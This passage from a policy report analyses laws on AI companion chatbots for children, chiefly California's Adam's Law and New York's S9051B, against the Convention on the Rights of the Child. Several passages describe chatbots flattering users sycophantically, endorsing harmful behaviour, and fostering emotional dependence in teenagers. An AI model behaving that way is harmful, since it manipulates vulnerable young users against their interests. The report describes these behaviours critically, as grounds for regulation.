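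This reply only partly works for a chatbot with millions of users. The Committee on the Rights of the Child wants governments to hear a representative sample when a decision affects many children, and a company's default setting affects far more children than most government decisions. How much the sample matters depends on what the company needs to learn. One teenager can reveal that a character's messages draw her back to the chatbot at midnight. The company needs a representative sample, including teenagers who have stopped using the chatbot, to estimate how many others have the same problem. A company that consults a dozen keen volunteers can therefore use their reports to find faults, but not to claim that teenagers approve of the product.

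The hardest objection to answer is that consultation can be for show. Lundy addresses this in her 2018 article *In defence of tokenism*, where she asks whether a token effort may be a useful step towards real participation. She argues that an imperfect consultation is better than none, as long as it does no harm and the adults are willing to listen. She compares it to schooling, which nobody would deny a child because the school falls short of the ideal.

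The comparison with schools fits public bodies better than companies. A child in a bad school usually still learns something. A company can use a powerless youth council for publicity and cite it to regulators, while the teenagers may end up lending their names to a product that harms others. Lundy's condition that adults must be genuinely willing to listen rules this out in principle, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company meets it.

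A company that consults a council of teenagers could publish a dated list of what they asked for, what it changed, and what it refused and why. Regulators and the next teenagers it tries to recruit could then see whether it had refused every request. Giving feedback is harder after an anonymous survey because the organisers cannot write back to the children who answered. *Me & AI* handles this by posting updates on a public website, where the children can check what became of their answers.

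## Laws on chatbots for children: California, New York and states bound by the Convention

Most of the safeguards described so far are company policy, which a new owner can drop. Legislators have started to make some of them compulsory. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse counts twelve US states that had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. California and New York went further that autumn. The United States has not ratified the Convention, so neither state had to apply it. Most of the ratifying countries discussed below rely on broader laws about children online.

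### What is in force in California, and what replaces it

The California rules in force in December 2026 come from Senate Bill 243, which became law on 13 October 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 243*, 2025). A company must tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. It must also publish and follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. A company therefore has fewer duties to a minor if it never finds out the user's age.

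Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 but promised a new one that would let young people use AI "in the best interests of children". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators, Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure together, but halted it after child safety groups objected. Legislators built on the measure's framework, so the resulting law, named after Adam Raine, originated partly with OpenAI, the company his parents are suing.

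That law is SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), does not contain the phrase "best interests". Legislators dropped the June draft's annual audits and its default setting that deleted conversations within 48 hours, so descriptions based on that draft can mislead.

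Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and removes SB 243's rules for known minors, but most of the replacements start on 1 July. As written, the law leaves a six-month gap in which California will have no chatbot rule on break reminders or sexually explicit material for minors. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

### Checking everyone's age, or protecting everyone

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what the system can do, not how its maker sells it. Eichen and Leong (2026), in the law firm analysis *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, along with chatbots that colleges provide only for education or that employers provide only for staff.

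Every covered company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The second option avoids age checks at first, but an adult who wants the child settings removed will still have to prove her age.

Apps will usually get the user's age from the phone. Under a separate California law, operating systems collect an age when someone sets up an account and pass on one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. This protects privacy because the company never sees a passport or a face. But the band may be wrong if someone entered the wrong age or if a child is using a parent's tablet.

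Where there is no usable age signal, such as in a web browser, companies must follow the standard in California's social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations would accept facial estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement. A false birthday may therefore still be accepted if a child enters it on a new phone, but not if they type it into a website.

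### Adam's Law's assessment beside UNICEF's

From July 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbot must assess the chatbot before releasing or substantially changing it. The assessment covers foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The company must explain how it tested for these harms, justify its choice if it used only public benchmarks, and document what it did to reduce the risks.

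| Element | Child rights impact assessment | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | All the rights in the Convention | Four listed harms |
| Timing | Before launch and after changes | Before a new release or substantial change, so an unchanged older chatbot needs none |
| Children's views | Part of the assessment | Not required. The company describes any experts it consulted |
| Benefits to children | Recorded, along with what a restriction would take away | Not required |
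| Severity and likelihood | Rated for each impact | No rating required |
| Differences between children | Required | Not required |
| Publication | The assessment or its findings | A high-level safety policy, and later a summary of the audit |
| Checking afterwards | The team asks whether its measures worked | An outside auditor reviews the measures and the testing |
| Enforcement | None, unless national law adds it | Penalties and lawsuits |

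Several of these gaps appeared late in the drafting. Under the June draft, companies were to consider the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups and data from actual use. An earlier version also required an assessment by July 2027 even for chatbots already on the market.

Using the narrower list, the team behind Wren, the invented companion app, would very probably find the 10,000 dependent teenagers, because the list includes severe psychological harm. The team might not find the growing archive of conversations, because the law counts only a "highly offensive" intrusion on privacy and nobody has leaked anything yet. Nothing on the list would give the team a reason to ask about story mode.

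The California assessment is stronger in one important respect because it is mandatory, and few companies have published a child rights assessment voluntarily.

#### Audits

Companies that admit children need an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch for later products, and another every two years. The lead auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury. The company sends the attorney general a summary. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause, and must keep it confidential. The company also posts a shorter summary on its website, so the public will learn whether the auditor was satisfied but little about the reasons.

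Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption will save genuine start-ups a large bill, but it will also cover most companion apps. Judging by its auction price, Character.AI would almost certainly have qualified.

### Default settings, parents and crises

For users under 18, the chatbot must start with memory and push notifications off and with limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults. However, a company may let 16- and 17-year-olds return to old conversations if it builds no lasting profile, and may switch memory on for them if it has effective safeguards.

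The limits on notifications and memory follow from the same concerns as the settings proposed earlier for a lonely 15-year-old, but they differ in who decides. Under Adam's Law she cannot turn on a short, visible list of memories herself, whatever her reasons, and a girl whose parents take no interest in her phone has no way to ask for one. Article 12 of the Convention would give the child's wishes some weight.

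The two-hour limit is the hardest default to justify. It suits a companion app that profits from long conversations. But if the definition also covers ChatGPT, a 17-year-old who spends Saturday morning revising chemistry with it could be locked out that night.

The law also lists fourteen kinds of output that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. Many correspond to features analysed earlier, such as claiming to be human or to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, flattering excessively, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The law bans advertising in chats based on a child's personal information, but companies may show advertisements that match what she says she wants to buy. The ban on selling children's data takes effect about seven months too late to cover the chats in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

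Under the crisis rules, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must either tell a linked parent or connect the child directly to a helpline. It must not tell a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. If it does tell a parent, it must let the child know. These rules would protect Amara, the fictional 14-year-old with an abusive father.

A separate section requires the company to notify a parent "if practicable" once it knows that a child has seriously harmed herself following her conversations with the chatbot. This section lacks the exception for dangerous parents, so Amara would be less protected after she hurt herself than before. The attorney general or a later amendment could fix this by adding one line.

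### The incentive to exclude teenagers

A company that keeps minors out must check ages and publish a description of how it does so, and it faces penalties if it fails. It is exempt from the requirements on assessment, defaults, banned outputs and audits. Character.AI's rule against open-ended chat for minors and Anthropic's adults-only rule for Claude both fit this approach.

Suppose each of Wren's 200,000 teenagers brings in $10 a year and the protections for children cost $3 million a year to run. Wren would lose $1 million a year by keeping them, so it would ask them to leave. To break even, it would need $15 a year from each teenager, while a rival with two million teenagers and the same costs would need only $1.50. The law could therefore leave teenagers with a few very large companies, though the audit exemption reduces this effect.

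There is a reasonable case for the incentive, since a company that will not do the work should not serve children. Vosloo and Aptel's advice to withhold doubtful technology supports this. Companies can't rely on a birthday typed into a browser, so fewer children should get back in than got past Character.AI.

A child who uses the adult version of a chatbot that excludes children has none of the protective defaults. She also cannot use the new right to sue, which covers only breaches of duties that apply to companies admitting children. She is still covered by the suicide protocol and can still bring a claim under the older SB 243 or for ordinary negligence. Because the company did no assessment, nobody has had to record how many teenagers lost something they valued or where they went. Requiring companies to publish a short assessment of the exclusion would cost far less than full compliance,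 and companies would no longer benefit from failing to examine its effects.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation by a company that admits children, and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting Wren's 10,000 dependent teenagers could cost the company $50 million. Children can sue for actual harm, but legislators removed the punitive damages that an earlier version allowed.

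California Governor Gavin Newsom also signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for under-16s, DanvilleSanRamon reported. The moratorium deprives children of a form of play that Article 31 protects, but it has an end date, unlike most companies' decisions to exclude teenagers.

### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists things a chatbot may not do with anyone under 18, whereas California's law combines assessments, settings and audits. New York's law requires no risk assessment and makes no exception for parental consent.

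The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and adapts its answers, not just companion apps. It exempts systems that serve only a narrow purpose, such as customer service or technical help, and cannot discuss anything else.

The right-hand column applies the necessity test from paragraph 59 of General comment No. 25.

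| What the chatbot may not do | Is the limit necessary? |
|---|---|
| Suggest it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions | For sincere claims, yes. For stories, no |
| Imply a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user | Yes for a friend or therapist, doubtful for a tutor |
| Present opinions as its own, or make emotional appeals | Yes for appeals, doubtful for opinions |
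| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | Yes, though the law defines neither |
| Raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response | Doubtful |
| Use health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Yes for young children, doubtful for older teenagers |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Yes |
| Use other features that the attorney general finds simulate companionship or deceive minors | Depends on the regulations |
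| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Yes |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | Yes, with an exception for abuse |
| Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Yes |
| Produce sexually explicit material | Yes |

The ban on fictional characters harms children's other rights the most. Read literally, it stops a 12-year-old from interviewing Cleopatra for a history project and a 16-year-old from rehearsing a scene with an imaginary pirate. Sewell Setzer's role-play shows why legislators might want such a rule. But California has a milder one, which bars a chatbot from claiming to be human or expressing romantic interest and still allows stories.

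The emotion rule could also discourage chatbots from asking about a child's welfare. If a girl mentions that she has stopped eating lunch at school, a good listener asks whether something is wrong, but a cautious company may decide that this question goes beyond a direct response to what she wrote. If she says explicitly that she wants to die, asking whether she is in danger should comply with the rule, because the question responds directly to her statement.

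If a girl tells a chatbot every week that she feels hopeless, New York's rules bar it from using what she said the week before. Neither she nor her parents can opt in to allow this, so the rules entirely favour privacy in her case.

The rule against secrecy is sound for most families, but a chatbot would break it by advising a girl with a violent father to delete the conversation. California's list at least states that a chatbot may give children information about abuse.

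The sexual content rule uses a federal definition concerned with graphic conduct, so it should still allow plain answers about contraception.

#### Precision and proportion

Human rights law expects a restriction to be clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told LaCasse that several categories are broad or undefined and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. Regulations from the attorney general could fix much of this, but they may not be in place when the law takes effect.

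The law also fails on evolving capacities, because it treats a 17-year-old and a 7-year-old the same. It does not require companies to explain the limits to children, as called for in paragraph 59. About half of the list would pass the test as written, and most of the rest would pass with an exception for fiction and a lighter rule for users over 16.

#### Age checks and penalties

A company may offer the banned features only to users it has established are adults. It can accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the age data immediately after the check. A company that removes these features for everybody needs no age check, which is a better incentive than California's.

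Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and can seek up to $25,000 per violation and a court order to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. A child who has been harmed can complain through a website but cannot sue under the law herself.

California requires "reasonable measures" against bad outputs. New York's bill makes no such allowance, though even the best models sometimes break their own rules. If a court counted each flattering reply as a violation, one such reply to each of 1,000 teenagers could cost a company $25 million. This supports the Business Council of New York State's warning, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), that the bill would in effect ban minors from essential online tools. The Council represents businesses that would have to comply, and a company could still offer teenagers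 a plain, impersonal assistant. But a company unsure whether its model can stay impersonal has good reason to exclude them.

Supporters see the bluntness as a strength. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the measure "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). His organisation is not neutral, because it helped develop the bill with the attorney general's office, as the New York State Senate announced. In its announcement, the Senate credited research on young users but did not mention consulting any of them.

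### Countries that have ratified the Convention

All member states of the European Union are parties to the Convention, though the EU itself is not. Under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, platforms open to minors must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on this duty that make children's best interests a primary consideration. The Commission asks platforms to review risks with children's participation, and advises against switching on AI chatbots for minors by default or steering minors towards them. Snapchat's practice of fixing My AI at the top of the chat list is hard to reconcile with that advice.

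The guidelines are not binding, though the Commission uses them to judge compliance. They also do not cover many chatbots, because the Act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public. Character.AI, where users publish characters, probably qualifies, while an app for private conversations with a chatbot probably does not. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm.

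Australia has gone furthest in restricting content. Industry associations drafted codes that the online safety regulator, eSafety, registered in September 2025. Since March 2026, the codes have required companion chatbots to keep sexual, violent and self-harm material away from under-18s, with age checks where the risk requires them. Companies that break the codes face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The codes deal mainly with what a chatbot may show a child, so they largely do not cover companions that show nothing harmful but that a child cannot stop using.

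Brazil's digital statute for children and adolescents, in force since March 2026, covers any digital product that children are likely to use, including chatbots, although legislators did not write it for them. It defines best interests to include privacy, safety, health, access to information and participation in society, a definition close to the Committee's view. It also bans profiling children for advertising.

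China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. Under the draft, a company would need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, and would have to provide a mode for minors with parental controls. If a user spoke of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. That would provide the live adult whom Advisy lacks, but notifying a dangerous guardian would put the child at risk. The final rules may differ from the draft.

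| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Best interests | Children's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Absent | Absent |
| California, Adam's Law | Most duties start in July 2027 | Absent | Children test the interface every two years from 2028 |
| New York, S9051B | Starts in January 2027 | Absent | Absent |
| EU guidelines | Issued in July 2025, not binding | A primary consideration | Platforms should seek them |
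| Australian codes | In force since March 2026 | The Act behind them refers to the Convention | Public consultation on draft codes |
| Brazilian statute | In force since March 2026 | Defined in the law | Participation is part of the definition |
| Chinese rules | Described here from the 2025 draft | In the general law on minors | In the general law on minors |

California's interface test is the only duty in the two American laws that requires companies to involve children. The company must use representative samples of children and parents, which meets one of the Committee's demands, but it only has to find out whether they can find and use the safety features, not whether they think those features are right.

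Whether a country has ratified the Convention does not determine how useful its laws are to chatbot designers. California requires push notifications to be off, although the United States has not ratified the Convention. Brazil has ratified it, but designers there have to work out what putting the child's best interests first means for push notifications.

### Objections to these laws, and replies

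Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation makes the most detailed case against this kind of regulation, opposing content restrictions, time limits, bans on targeted advertising, rules aimed at sycophancy and age checks for all users. Ambrose instead proposes a "child flag" that parents can set once on a device, better parental controls, more research and rules for conversations about suicide.

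The child flag resembles California's age signal, except that a parent has to opt in. It would collect less data about adults, but it wouldn't protect children whose parents never set it, and Torney and Radesky's experience with social media suggests there would be many such children. Under Ambrose's proposal, the flag would also block children only from age-restricted content, so parents would have to deal with emotional dependence themselves.

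The evidence on sycophancy favours the legislators. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a study by Stanford computer scientists which found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. A single such exchange made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. Ambrose's position on advertising conflicts with the Committee's call for a ban on commercial profiling. Ambrose argues more persuasively against time limits, which treat an hour of algebra with a chatbot the same as an hour of flirting with one.

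Businesses object to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that called the bill overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network argued that it would burden start-ups disproportionately. The Wren figures suggest that both complaints are partly justified. But McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have also been trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products.

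Ambrose also warns of a patchwork of state laws, with nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced. California and New York impose different kinds of rules, so a company couldn't just follow the stricter state's rules everywhere and would have to obey both. A federal law would be simpler. Congress has done little, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, according to ABC News.

Not all privacy advocates oppose these laws. Oakland Privacy offered to support the California bill if legislators strengthened it. The objection to checking everyone's age remains serious, because adults lose some anonymity in order to protect children. New York's deletion rule and California's age bands reduce but do not eliminate that loss.

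#### Free expression and the courts

The free-expression objection is that limiting what a chatbot can output also limits what its users can read. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that, without constitutional protection for chatbot output, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, barred claims like Megan Garcia's.

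This objection also matters in child rights law, because Article 13 of the Convention protects the same freedom to receive information, and a gay teenager in a hostile town would be the first to suffer from such an order. The defence is that a rule against chatbots pretending to love a child restricts no idea, since the child can still ask about love, sex or politics and get an answer. That defence works for nearly all of California's list. It is weaker for New York's rule against personal opinions, and weakest for its rule against fictional characters, because there the banned feature is itself the expression.

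No court challenge to SB 243, Adam's Law or S9051B is known so far. NetChoice, which fought California's 2022 law over its best interests standard, has sued New York over a related statute, the SAFE for Kids Act on addictive social media feeds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). The litigation over the 2022 law may help explain why California and New York listed specific harms and features and left out a best interests standard.

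The new suit matters for chatbots because S9051B borrows its age-check methods from the SAFE for Kids Act. If a court blocked that Act, S9051B would instead require companies to use a reasonable method that meets its own conditions. A narrow ruling on social media feeds would therefore leave the chatbot law in force. A ruling that states may not require age checks before adults can use lawful services would probably invalidate the age checks central to S9051B, and put California's at risk too.
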